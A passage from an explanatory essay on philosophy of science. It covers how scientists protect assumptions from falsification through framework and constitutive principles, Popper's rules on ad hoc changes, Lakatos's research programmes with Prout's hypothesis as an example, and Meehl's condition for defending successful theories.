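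Choi and colleagues found an average score of 0.881, so they had to shrink the budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. People over a certain age scored about 5 percentage points lower than the young, and people on low incomes about 3 points lower than those on high incomes. In an earlier laboratory study at Berkeley, 93 students and staff made 50 choices each and averaged 0.954.

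Consistency is a weak requirement, because someone who always puts every point into the same account scores 1, even though the other account is often cheaper and just as likely to pay out. To detect this, the researchers added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped and scored the combined set. The average score fell to 0.733. The exact claim that everyone has one stable preference and never makes mistakes is therefore false, and the more specific claim that people also avoid plainly worse gambles fits the choices even less well.

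Choi and colleagues accept that a change in some unobserved influence on people's preferences could produce inconsistent choices. It is hard to believe that many people's taste for risk shifted back and forth during 25 similar questions, but their choices do not rule it out. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the data on household wealth. Among 517 households, those with a consistency score one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent more wealth, after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences. The researchers take the score to measure how well people make decisions. A defender of maximisation could answer that people with unsteady tastes also save less. That may be true, but it is a new, specific claim that researchers could test by asking the same people the same questions a month apart.

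### Revising the specific assumptions first

Maxwell thinks that physics depends on a metaphysical assumption that physicists seldom state. For any successful theory, anyone can invent rivals that fit the evidence equally well, such as "Newton's law holds until 2050 and a different law holds after that". Physicists do not consider these patchwork theories, so Maxwell infers that they assume the universe is not a patchwork. He criticises Popper for leaving this assumption outside science, where nobody has to defend it, and wants physicists to state it so that they can improve it.

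He proposes to arrange the assumptions of physics in levels, with the evidence at the bottom. Above it come:

1. The accepted theories, at present general relativity and the standard model of particle physics.
2. A specific picture of what the world is made of, such as hard particles, fields or quantum strings.
3. The assumption that some single, unified physical theory is true.
4. The assumption that the universe is comprehensible in some way or other.
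5. At the top, the assumption that we can learn something about our local surroundings.

(Maxwell has one more level, between the last two.) When assumptions at different levels clash, physicists should usually revise the more specific one. This is partly because if a specific assumption entails a general one, the general one is true whenever the specific one is, and so is at least as probable. The history of physics also supports this approach. Physicists have replaced their picture of what the world is made of several times while continuing to search for a unified theory.

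An assumption can be probable because it has very little content, and the advice to revise specific assumptions first does not specify when to stop revising them. Maxwell's own example shows the risk. Galileo replaced the Aristotelian idea of how nature is comprehensible with the idea that the book of nature is written in mathematics, which Maxwell counts as a change at the level of the unified theory. An Aristotelian who followed the advice would have kept adjusting his account of falling bodies. Maxwell allows for exceptions to the advice, but physicists would have to recognise one at the time.

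He also admits that there is no evidence for the top-level assumption. He accepts it permanently because, if it is false, we will learn nothing no matter what we assume. That makes it sensible to rely on the assumption, but it does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

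## Principles that a test must take for granted

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that some statements much more specific than Maxwell's top-level assumption, including parts of Newton's physics, once had a milder form of the same protection from falsification. Physicists relied on them in many experiments, and nobody knew of a result that would count against them. Other philosophers go further and claim that some principles give the rest of a theory its meaning, so that without them there would be nothing to test.

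### Kinetic energy before and after Einstein

Before Einstein, physicists defined the kinetic energy of a moving body as half its mass times the square of its speed:

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2.$$

Suppose a physicist in 1880 drops a 2-kilogram weight from a height of 5 metres. The weight loses about 98 joules of potential energy, so it should gain 98 joules of kinetic energy and land at 9.9 metres per second. She measures 9.7, which gives only 94 joules. She will look for the other 4 joules in the air the weight pushed aside, or suspect her timer. She is very unlikely to blame the formula, and if she did, she would not know what to use instead.

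Putnam called such statements *framework principles* in a 1962 essay. Tsou (2010) explains in *Putnam’s Account of Apriority and Scientific Change* that these are principles scientists use as auxiliary assumptions in "an overwhelming number of experiments", none of which puts the principles at risk. Putnam's other examples include Euclidean geometry and Newton's second law of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration (f = ma).

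The formula for kinetic energy turned out to be only approximately true. In special relativity, Einstein required the laws of physics to be the same for all observers who move at a constant velocity relative to each other, and the old formula did not meet this requirement. Leaving aside the energy a body has when it is at rest, the new formula begins

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{3}{8}\frac{mv^4}{c^2} + \dots,$$

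where c is the speed of light. For a bullet travelling at a kilometre per second, the extra terms add less than one part in 100 billion. For fast particles they matter a great deal. According to the old formula, an electron accelerated through a million volts should travel at almost twice the speed of light, but it actually travels at about 94 per cent of that speed.

Even a definition can turn out to be wrong. Physicists could have kept ½mv² as the meaning of "kinetic energy", but then the term would no longer have referred to the energy that a body gains when a force speeds it up. They had relied on that connection for decades and preferred to keep it. Putnam allowed that the formula may have begun as a stipulation and Newton's law of gravitation as a generalisation from the motions of planets and moons. By the nineteenth century, however, physicists were using both in the same way, so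 a principle's origin does not determine how well protected it is later.

Putnam concluded that only a rival theory can overthrow a framework principle. Mueller's *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction* quotes his summary of the physicists' attitude to Euclidean geometry: "give us a rival conceptual system, and some reason for accepting it". Before mathematicians such as Lobachevsky and Riemann developed other geometries, nobody knew how to find evidence against Euclid's, or whether there could be any, so Putnam did not mean that physicists were stubborn or lacked imagination. A framework principle's position in a theory therefore makes it immune to every test that people know how to carry out at the time. But Putnam agreed with Quine that no statement is immune to revision forever.

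### Why a rival theory is usually necessary

Dropping a framework principle without replacing it means losing predictions, as does giving up every assumption about the matter near the sun, but the loss is larger. In an example from Mueller, particles land on a screen in places that a physicist did not predict. If she responds by giving up the conservation of energy, she loses her own prediction and also the successful ones that others have made with the same principle in unrelated experiments.

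A comparison between two theories does not test the assumptions they share. For example, physicists might use the conservation of energy to derive a reading between 10 and 12 from one theory and between 15 and 17 from another. A reading of 11 would favour the first theory and a reading of 16 would favour the second, but neither would count against the conservation of energy.

A reading of 25, though, would cast doubt on the shared assumption. Something similar happened in the 1920s with beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else comes out, all the electrons from one kind of nucleus should have the same energy, but physicists found that their energies vary widely. Niels Bohr suggested that energy might not be conserved in these decays. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the missing energy, and experimenters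 detected it in 1956.

Bohr was wrong, but his proposal was not foolish, and he made it without a worked-out rival theory. Putnam's claim that *only* a rival can overthrow a framework principle therefore seems slightly too strong. A persistent anomaly can lead a good physicist to consider giving up such a principle in one area while keeping it elsewhere. Giving it up is much less attractive without a replacement, and most physicists preferred to accept Pauli's particle and keep the conservation of energy.

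### Laws that give other laws their meaning

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant argued that Euclidean geometry and the basic laws of mechanics were a priori, meaning known independently of experience. He thought they were certain forever, and that physics would be impossible without them. Einstein's theories contradicted both the geometry and the mechanics.

In 1920, Hans Reichenbach separated two meanings of "a priori" that Kant had combined (Friedman 2002, *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*). In one sense, an a priori principle can never be revised, and Reichenbach thought relativity had shown that physics has no such principles. In the other sense, an a priori principle is *constitutive*, meaning that a theory's ordinary laws need it to be about anything observable. Reichenbach thought every physical theory has constitutive principles, but that they change when the theory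 changes. For example, Newtonian physics presupposes that space is Euclidean everywhere, while general relativity presupposes this only for infinitely small regions.

Friedman defends a similar view, and his main example is Newton's law of gravitation. His argument runs as follows:

1. According to the law of gravitation, any two bodies accelerate towards each other.
2. A body accelerates only relative to some frame of reference, such as the ground or the stars.
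3. Since every body is accelerating, no body is at rest in the frame that the law requires.
4. The right frames are those in which Newton's laws of motion hold, which physicists call inertial frames.
5. So without the laws of motion, nobody could say which accelerations the law of gravitation describes, and it would have no observable consequences.

The moon's measured acceleration depends heavily on the frame of reference. Measured against the stars, the moon accelerates towards the earth at about 0.0027 metres per second squared, as Newton's law predicts. Measured against the ground, it circles the earth about once every 25 hours, so it accelerates at about 1.9 metres per second squared. An astronomer who used the ground as her frame would conclude that Newton's law was wrong by a factor of about 700.

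Friedman concludes that the laws of motion and the law of gravitation have different roles in a test. An observation of a planet can count against the law of gravitation only if astronomers have already accepted the laws of motion. The laws of motion in turn depend on mathematics. They involve acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes at an instant, and Newton had to invent calculus to deal with such rates.

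Friedman finds the same structure in general relativity. Einstein's equations describe how matter curves space and time. To connect this curvature with anything observable, physicists also need the principle of equivalence, which in his formulation implies that bodies affected only by gravity follow the straightest possible paths. Without this principle, the equations would be "an empty mathematical formalism", and the orbit of Mercury could not have counted for or against them.

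One objection to step 4 is that astronomers could choose the stars as their frame and measure accelerations against them, without mentioning the laws of motion. Friedman could reply that stars attract each other, so they provide only an approximate frame. He could add that astronomers choose the stars over the ground because the laws of motion hold much more accurately in that frame. This seems right, but it shows only that tests of gravitation need some standard of unaccelerated motion, and Newton's laws are one way of supplying it.

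A more important limit on the argument is that constitutive principles can still be wrong. Newton's laws of motion, including the principle of inertia, require a single reference frame in which they hold for every body at once. According to general relativity, no frame does this exactly across a region as large as the solar system. So the laws that had to be assumed in order to test Newton's law of gravitation were also claims about the world, and they turned out to be false.

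### Kuhn on the second law

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that physicists committed to Newton's theory treat the second law, f = ma, almost like a statement of logic. In a later edition he described the equation as a pattern for constructing laws, in which physicists fill in f differently for each kind of problem. For a falling object, f is the object's mass times the strength of gravity, and for a spring it is a constant times the distance the spring is stretched.

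Suppose a spring pulls a 2-kilogram trolley with a force of 6 newtons. Newton's second law then implies an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the trolley accelerates at only 2.5, a physicist will calculate that the total force is 5 newtons and attribute the missing newton to friction. If the force f in the law can be any force at all, the law amounts to "for every acceleration there is some force", which no measurement can contradict.

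The law has testable consequences once she says where the forces come from. If friction accounts for the missing newton, she should be able to measure it separately by pulling the trolley slowly along the track with a spring balance. As Tsou recounts, the philosopher William Wimsatt built on Kuhn's idea to explain how an empirical law can gradually come to be treated as a definition. Scientists apply a successful law to more and more kinds of cases, and its wording becomes more abstract until no single case can refute it.

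### Hinges and the riverbed

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a much wider range of protected beliefs in notes written shortly before his death in 1951 and later published as *On Certainty*. He compared some beliefs to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. We can doubt or investigate something only if we leave other things undoubted. If you looked down and failed to see your hands, for example, you would have at least as much reason to doubt your eyes as to doubt that you had hands.

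Wittgenstein also compared our beliefs to a river. Some have hardened into a bed that channels the rest, but the bed can shift, and there is no sharp boundary between it and the moving water. This comparison makes clearer than the hinge image does that the beliefs we take for granted can change.

One of Wittgenstein's own examples shows that beliefs taken for granted can change. He wrote in *On Certainty* that everyone believes it is impossible to get to the moon. The book appeared in 1969, the year astronauts first walked there. Engineers overturned the belief using Newton's physics, without needing a rival theory. The belief had been a hinge in the sense that people would have dismissed any report of a trip to the moon, but it was not constitutive, because no law depended on it for its meaning.

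### Presupposed or only entrenched?

The moon example suggests an objection to Friedman. Quine could explain why framework principles are protected without giving them any special role, because he had already observed that we are most reluctant to change the beliefs on which many others depend, which philosophers call *entrenched*. If physicists have used a principle in thousands of calculations, revising it would disrupt much of their work, and this may be the only reason they never blame it when a prediction fails. "Constitutive" would then mean only "deeply entrenched".

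Friedman replies that the constitutive principles of Newton's and Einstein's theories had that role from the start, before anyone had a chance to entrench them. When Newton published his theory in 1687, the calculus was new and controversial, and his laws of motion were no better established than his law of gravitation. The principle of equivalence was just as unfamiliar when Einstein built general relativity on it.

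The calculus is a weaker example than the others. Friedman himself mentions that Newton disguised his use of it in the *Principia* by presenting his proofs as traditional geometry. If Newton could state the theory that way, physicists did not strictly need the calculus to state it. But his geometrical proofs rely on lengths that shrink towards zero, so he still needed some mathematics of limits, even if he could choose the notation.

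Tsou adds a case in which a claim was entrenched but not constitutive. Avogadro's number, about 6.022 × 10²³, is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. It became one of the most firmly established figures in science, and changing it substantially would have disrupted much of chemistry and physics. But scientists could easily test it. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen independent ways of finding it, based on phenomena as different as radioactivity and the jiggling of tiny grains in water. Very different results from these methods would have shown scientists that something was wrong.

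The two properties can therefore occur separately:

| Principle | Do other laws need it to have testable meaning? | Is it entrenched? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newton's second law in 1850 | Yes | Yes |
| Newton's second law in 1687 | Yes | No |
| Avogadro's number in 1950 | No | Yes |
| The existence of Vulcan in 1860 | No | No |

A principle that was once tested can also become one that tests take for granted. In 2019 the International System of Units fixed Avogadro's number by definition. A laboratory that repeated one of Perrin's measurements today and got a different value would have to conclude that it had made a mistake or that its sample was not exactly one mole.

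Stump (2015), in *Conceptual Change and the Philosophy of Science*, accepts Quine's view that all constitutive principles are ultimately empirical. He objects only that Quine overlooked a one-way dependence, since scientists could not state many of their more specific claims, let alone test them, without these principles. A follower of Quine could accept this modest position by adding that some beliefs in the web depend on others in this one-way sense. But a follower of Quine cannot explain the dependence as scientists' reluctance to give up the principles, because Newton's law of gravitation depended on his laws of motion before anyone was reluctant to give those laws up.

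Stump's opening example is less clear. A biologist opens a new box of sterile dishes, finds something growing in one and throws it away. She assumes that microbes contaminated the dish, and never considers that life might have arisen there spontaneously. Stump regards the claim that spontaneous generation does not occur as partly constitutive of biology, because biologists now use it to decide whether a dish is sterile. But people understood and tested this claim long before they accepted it, and Louis Pasteur's experiments helped to settle it. Biologists could test it again if sealed dishes kept producing growth after they had ruled out contamination. Laboratory routine depends on the claim, but the meaning of other biological laws does not, so it seems closer to an entrenched belief.

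### Different kinds of presupposition

In *A Fourfold Classification of Scientific Principles*, a paper accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Fasol objects that Friedman uses "constitutive" for principles that have very different functions. Fasol separates principles that belong to one theory from those that scientists keep when theories change. He also separates principles that give a concept its meaning from those that prescribe how nature must behave. The two distinctions produce four classes.

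The distinction between concepts and nature matters most for falsification. Einstein's rule for deciding whether distant events are simultaneous is about a concept. Suppose a flash of light leaves a clock at noon, reflects off a distant mirror and returns two seconds later. Einstein stipulated that the light reached the mirror one second after noon, which assumes that light travels at the same speed in both directions. Observers who set their clocks by this rule cannot use them to discover that light is faster one way than the other. They might find the rule inconvenient, but they could not show by measurement that it was false.

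By contrast, Reichenbach's early list of constitutive principles included the principle that a thing remains the same thing over time. Physicists had assumed this when they traced a particle's path. Fasol argues that quantum mechanics undermined it, because the electrons in an atom do not follow continuous, traceable paths. Such a principle makes a claim about the world, so it can be wrong even if every test relies on it.

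Friedman's favourite examples include the calculus, which makes it possible to define acceleration, and Newton's laws of motion, which also describe how bodies behave. Philosophers who call both "a priori" may wrongly treat the laws of motion as being as secure as the mathematics.

### Judging a new framework

If a framework determines what counts as a test, it is hard to see how scientists could test the framework itself. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought of frameworks as languages and concluded that choosing one is a practical decision, like choosing a tool. Kuhn at first compared a change of paradigm to a conversion. He later argued that some standards, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity, stay the same throughout the history of science, and that it is wrong to choose a theory that does worse by these standards than its rival.

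Friedman agrees that science has become steadily better at prediction, but he doesn't think this explains how supporters of an old framework and supporters of a new one can give each other reasons that both sides recognise. His own explanation has three parts.

The old principles usually turn out to be approximately true in the new framework. For instance, the equations of special relativity approach Newton's as speeds become small compared with that of light. This lets Einstein's supporters make sense of Newton, but it does not help a Newtonian who has not yet accepted relativity, because only the new theory shows where the approximation holds.

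Friedman therefore adds that new concepts develop out of old ones by understandable steps. Aristotle's followers thought that heavenly bodies naturally move in circles. Galileo kept part of this idea by treating steady horizontal motion as circular motion around the centre of the earth. Over a hundred metres, such a circle departs from a straight line by less than a millimetre, so he could treat the path as straight. This brought physicists close to the modern principle of inertia without a sudden break.

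Finally, philosophical debate can make a new framework worth considering before there is decisive evidence for it. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that measurements with rigid rods reveal the geometry of space, while Poincaré considered geometry a convention. Einstein drew on this debate when he thought about a rapidly rotating disk. According to special relativity, a measuring rod laid along the rim contracts because it moves lengthwise, but a rod laid along the radius does not contract. If the rim moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, each rod on it shrinks to 80 per cent of its length, so more rods fit around the rim. The circumference then measures about 3.93 times the diameter instead of 3.14. By Helmholtz's standard, the geometry of the disk is not Euclidean. A Newtonian who knew the debate could follow this reasoning and see why someone might want a theory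 of gravity with curved geometry.

Philosophical frameworks conflict too, which is a problem for this part of Friedman's answer. On Friedman's own account, Einstein relied on Poincaré's idea of convention when he developed special relativity, and then followed Helmholtz in the case of the disk. A physicist who preferred Poincaré could have kept Euclidean geometry and said that the rods were distorted. The debate made both choices intelligible, but it did not show which was better. Friedman largely concedes this, since he says that philosophy's role is less to justify a new framework than to make it a reasonable option.

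He also claims that straightforward empirical testing is impossible during such a revolution, but Mercury is a counterexample. To find the unexplained part of the planet's motion, astronomers had to subtract the effect of the other planets, about 530 arcseconds per century, which they calculated from Newton's laws. Einstein could accept this calculation because the two theories agree almost exactly about how the planets disturb each other's orbits. Both sides could therefore agree that about 43 arcseconds remained, and only general relativity accounted for them. The comparison required the two theories to share only the assumptions used to obtain this figure, not a framework that was neutral on every question.

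## Assumptions protected by a decision

Astronomers needed Newton's laws of motion to test his law of gravitation, but they were free to give up the law of gravitation when a planet strayed from its predicted path. They usually decided to look for the mistake elsewhere, and this decision made the law immune to falsification. Such decisions can be sensible or stubborn. Popper tried to prevent the stubborn ones with rules. Lakatos thought that Popper's rules would also prevent much good science, and proposed judging these decisions by their results over many years.

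### Popper's rules

Popper admitted that logic cannot stop anyone from saving a theory, so he treated scientific method as a set of agreed rules, like the rules of chess. His supreme rule was that the other rules must not protect any statement from falsification. He listed four common ways of protecting a theory: adding an auxiliary assumption that removes the conflict, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, and doubting the theorist.

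An example from Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) shows how Popper's rules work. Suppose a law says that a thread breaks when it carries more than a certain weight. For one thread the limit is one pound, but when someone hangs a two-pound iron weight on it, it doesn't break. A defender of the law has several options:

| Explanation | New prediction |
| --- | --- |
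| A magnet hidden in the ceiling is pulling the iron up | A two-pound brass weight will break the thread |
| The thread is wet, and wet thread is stronger | The thread will break when it dries |
| The scales are faulty, and the weight is only one pound | Other scales will show one pound |
| This is a "superthread", and superthreads never break | None, if not breaking is the only sign of a superthread |

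Popper accepted a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the whole system more testable, as the first three explanations do. He allowed new definitions, but a theory with a new definition counted as a new theory that scientists had to test again. Anyone who doubted a repeatable experiment had to produce a counter-experiment, and could not just say that somebody would explain the result one day. However, he considered it harmless to blame a slip for a single measurement that nobody can repeat.

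The superthread is an *ad hoc change*, one that people make only to remove a failed prediction and that yields no new testable prediction. Popper quoted the chemist Joseph Black, who wrote that adjusting a hypothesis to fit the observations "will please the imagination but does not advance our knowledge".

### What counts as ad hoc

Popper's own example of an ad hoc hypothesis turned out to be a bad one. If the earth moves through an ether that carries light, the speed of light measured on earth should depend slightly on direction. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference and did not find it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that everything moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by just enough to hide the difference. The earth's diameter in that direction would shrink by about six centimetres.

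Popper wrote in 1934 that the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. He later added a note acknowledging that this was a mistake, as Grünbaum had pointed out. If an interferometer has two arms of different lengths, contraction alone cannot hide the earth's motion, and the readings should drift as the earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike built such an interferometer and reported in 1932 that they had found no such drift. The hypothesis was therefore falsifiable and, taken by itself, false.

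Popper then said that the example might still illustrate "degrees of adhocness", because the shrinkage hypothesis was less testable than special relativity. But if being ad hoc is a matter of degree, somebody has to decide what degree is acceptable. The degree can also change as instruments improve. Pauli's neutrino, for example, at first seemed almost impossible to detect.

Lakatos thought Popper's rule was too weak, because a defender can satisfy it by adding an unrelated testable claim, such as "This is a superthread, and the moon has a copper core". He also thought it was too strong, because scientists often make progress while listing exceptions they cannot yet explain. He would even accept "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones", so long as physicists regarded the seventeen as problems to solve.

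Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, goes further, arguing that Popper's idea of an ad hoc hypothesis is incoherent. In his view, an explanation is defective if it is circular, but a change is not defective merely because it makes a theory say less. The second point seems right. Suppose an ornithologist claims that birds nest where they hatched, and geese turn out not to. If she restricts her claim to other birds, she makes it less testable but also corrects it. She should not, however, count the correction as a success for her original theory.

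### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that philosophers should judge a *research programme*, a series of theories in which each version replaces the one before, rather than a single theory. Every important theory conflicts with some observations from the start, so scientists who dropped theories at the first refutation would have no important theories left.

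The versions of a theory in a research programme share a *hard core* of assumptions that the programme's supporters have agreed not to give up. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, such as those about starting conditions and instruments, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, supporters blame the belt, a rule Lakatos called the negative heuristic. In Newton's programme, the core was the laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt included the assumed number of planets.

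A theory's core may be falsifiable in its logical form, as Newton's law of gravitation is on Popper's account. Lakatos says such a core is irrefutable only because its supporters have decided to treat it that way. Or the core may be metaphysical in Popper's sense, like Descartes's claim that nature is a clockwork in which things move only by pushing each other. Lakatos applied the same test to both kinds of core.

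A research programme also has a plan for improving its theories, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton's first model had one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, treated the sun and planets as balls instead of points, let the balls spin and wobble, and let the planets attract each other. He started to look more anxiously at the observations only after making these changes. He knew that the early models were false, so he would have learned nothing new from a refutation of one of them.

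Without some test of the results, the negative heuristic would allow people to protect anything. Lakatos's test has two parts:

1. Each new version should predict something that the previous version did not.
2. Some of these new predictions should come true, at least from time to time.

A programme that meets both conditions is *progressive*. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only reinterpret results that others have already found. Descartes's followers, for example, redescribed Newton's gravitation in terms of pushes but predicted nothing new, which Lakatos called a merely linguistic exercise. He also required that changes follow from the programme's own plan, to exclude additions like the copper core.

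Lakatos's *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* uses an invented story to show how a scientist can meet the first condition without meeting the second. A physicist before Einstein finds that a small planet is off course and blames an unknown planet nearby. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and don't find it. He says a cloud of dust is hiding it, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Each explanation makes a new testable prediction, so he meets the first condition three times. He has not yet met the second, though physicists would have celebrated a victory for Newton if the last satellite had found the field.

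Lakatos argued that scientists should not drop even a degenerating programme until they have a better one. Popper himself had conceded in 1940 that some dogmatism is useful, because people who give up a theory too early never find out what it can do.

### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's best historical example comes from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout published an anonymous paper claiming that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The measured weights of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen are close to 12, 14 and 16 times that of hydrogen, but chlorine's is about 35.5 times. After years of very careful measurements, the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea was without foundation.

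The conflict depends on the word "pure". To deduce a prediction about chlorine, chemists needed the following premises:

- Core: The atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's.
- A1: A gas that has passed through all the chemists' purifying procedures is a pure element.
- A2: This sample of chlorine has passed through all of them.
- O: So its atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's.

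Stas measured the weight, found that O was false and blamed the core. Lakatos points out that a supporter of Prout could treat the core as established and use the same measurement to refute A1. In that case, the weight of 35.5 would show that the purified gas was still a mixture.

Prout knew from the start that many weights did not fit, and he blamed impurities. His supporters therefore planned to find better ways of separating substances. They improved several methods of purification, but the measured weight of chlorine did not change. The Swiss chemist Jean de Marignac accepted that Stas's measurements were exact but still suspected the methods. In the 1880s William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages and proposed new processes for separating the components, but these processes were wrong.

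Their opponents also had a good argument. In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell reasoned that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, experimenters could separate them. Nobody could, so he concluded that all hydrogen molecules are alike.

Both sides assumed that chemists can separate any two pure elements by chemical means. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues rejected this assumption. An element can have several *isotopes*, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but have different masses. About 75.8 per cent of chlorine atoms have a mass close to 35 and the rest have a mass close to 37, so the average is

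$$0.758 \times 35 + 0.242 \times 37 \approx 35.5.$$

The weight was an average, as Crookes thought. Maxwell was wrong even about hydrogen, since about one atom in 6,400 is roughly twice as heavy as the others.

Lakatos concludes that chemists never had a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. The case shows that a very accurate measurement can mislead people because of an assumption none of them has thought to state, but it is weaker evidence that persistence is worthwhile. Lakatos admits that the solution was a by-product of a distant programme in physics, so chemists who had given up on Prout in 1860 would have learned about isotopes just as soon.

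Physicists confirmed something close to Prout's idea, but his exact claim is false even for pure isotopes. An atom of the lighter chlorine isotope weighs about 0.9 per cent less than 35 hydrogen atoms, mainly because protons and neutrons lose energy, and with it mass, when they bind together. More than half of the particles in its nucleus are neutrons, which are not hydrogen.

### How long to wait

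In 1970 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test is useful in practice only with a time limit. Lakatos agreed that a degenerating programme can recover, so a supporter who has waited ten years without success can always propose waiting another ten. Any fixed limit would be arbitrary, and a limit of fifty years would have ended Prout's programme in 1865, long before anyone discovered isotopes.

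Lakatos's own examples support the objection. By his account, scientists took about a hundred years to accept Kepler's ellipses as crucial evidence for Newton and against Descartes. Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in water, was known for almost a century before it helped decide the dispute about atoms. He wrote that a defeated programme can come back if "sustained effort" leads to a successful new prediction, but he did not say how much effort was enough.

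Lakatos later replied that his test rates how well a programme is doing and does not prescribe what to do next. In his view, a scientist may stay with a programme that is doing badly if she admits that it is, and journals and funding bodies may refuse to support her. This is a reasonable reply, but in making it he concedes Feyerabend's main point. A chemist in 1890 could have used the test to see that Prout's programme was doing badly, but not to decide whether to leave it, and a funding body that wanted to use the test would have had to choose a time limit itself.

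### Whether scientists have a fixed core

Another objection is that scientists do not behave as Lakatos describes. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated from Newton's law that the moon's orbit should turn at only about half the observed rate. He blamed the law of gravitation and proposed adding a term to it. Two years later he found that he had left too much out of his calculation and withdrew the proposal. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Clairaut and Hall both worked with Newton's theory and were willing to change its supposed core.

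Lakatos could reply that a core belongs to a programme, not to each person who works on it. He expected many scientists to leave a programme when it was in trouble. He also allowed that a core forms gradually, which could explain Clairaut's case but hardly Hall's, since Hall wrote two centuries after Newton. If historians identify the core only afterwards, by looking for whatever nobody changed, they will find one in every programme that lasted. The claim that every programme has some core is then as hard to refute as the claim that every substance has a solvent.

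Bamford doubts that scientists need to protect anything by decision. He studied the discovery of Neptune in detail and found that astronomers in the 1840s knew very little about the region beyond Uranus. They had assumed that no planet there was affecting Uranus because this made the calculation easier, and they had little reason to believe it. When the calculation failed, suspecting that assumption before suspecting Newton's law was ordinary good reasoning. Bamford also distinguishes believing something from supposing it. An astronomer can suppose that Newton's law is true long enough to work out where a new planet would be, without deciding never to give it up.

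This explains Neptune better than a rule about hard cores does. Chlorine is harder to explain this way, because chemists in 1860 had good reasons to trust their purification methods. Anyone who kept blaming those methods was going against the evidence that they were reliable, and needed some further reason to do so.

### Meehl's condition

The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed in 1990 that a theory's past successes can provide such a reason. He reasoned that repeated success suggests a theory's core is close to the truth, so the mistake is more likely to be somewhere else. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on Meehl's article of the same title, quotes his rule that it is not rational to go to this much trouble "unless the theory already has money in the bank". The theory must also not be part of a degenerating programme. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude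 Theory of Science* adds that Meehl wanted defenders of even a successful theory to avoid ad hoc changes.

Meehl credited Wesley Salmon with the principle that successful predictions count in a theory's favor only if they would be "damn strange coincidences" were the theory false. One of Meehl's examples is a theory about the weather. Correctly predicting that it will rain next April would not count in the theory's favor. Correctly predicting which five days of the month will be wet would be impressive, because someone choosing five days at random would have one chance in 142,506 of getting them all right. Predicting the amount of rain on each of those days would be more impressive still.

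By this standard, a theory whose precise prediction narrowly fails can deserve more credit than one whose vague prediction succeeds. The reading notes compare two predictions about a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts that it will be above 0, and the other that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3. The measured value is 0.4. The first prediction is correct, but half of all possible values would have made it so. Meehl would take the second theory more seriously, because its prediction allowed only a tenth of the range and missed by only a twentieth of the range.

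He thought most theories in psychology did not merit a defence, because they predict only that two things are related and in which direction. In large samples, almost everything is related to almost everything else. When thousands of people answered a 550-item personality questionnaire, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 items. In another analysis, 92 per cent of all pairs of variables were significantly related. A psychologist who tossed a coin to predict the direction of each relation would therefore have found a significant result in the predicted direction about 46 per cent of the time.

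Under Meehl's condition, an assumption can lose its protection, and people can apply the condition before they know how a dispute will end. It would have given Prout's supporters only modest grounds for protecting his hypothesis. Many atomic weights were close to whole numbers, but Prout had based his hypothesis on such figures, so they did not count as risky predictions.

The condition has two weaknesses. First, a new theory has no record, so Lakatos, who wanted scientists to treat young programmes leniently, would have thought the condition too strict. Second, a good record does not show where the next mistake is. Newton's law already had an excellent record when Leverrier used it to predict Neptune correctly. That success improved the record further, but his later prediction of Vulcan was wrong.

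### When a leading scientist dies

These proposals assume that scientists protect assumptions for reasons they could state. Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, suspected otherwise, remarking that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happens to a research field after such a death. They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of the 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the economists collected the articles closest to it in topic. They treated each of the resulting 3,076 collections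 as a small subfield.

They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. Before the deaths, the two groups were developing in much the same way. The economists then compared the change in the first group's output after the deaths with the change in the second group's output over the same years.

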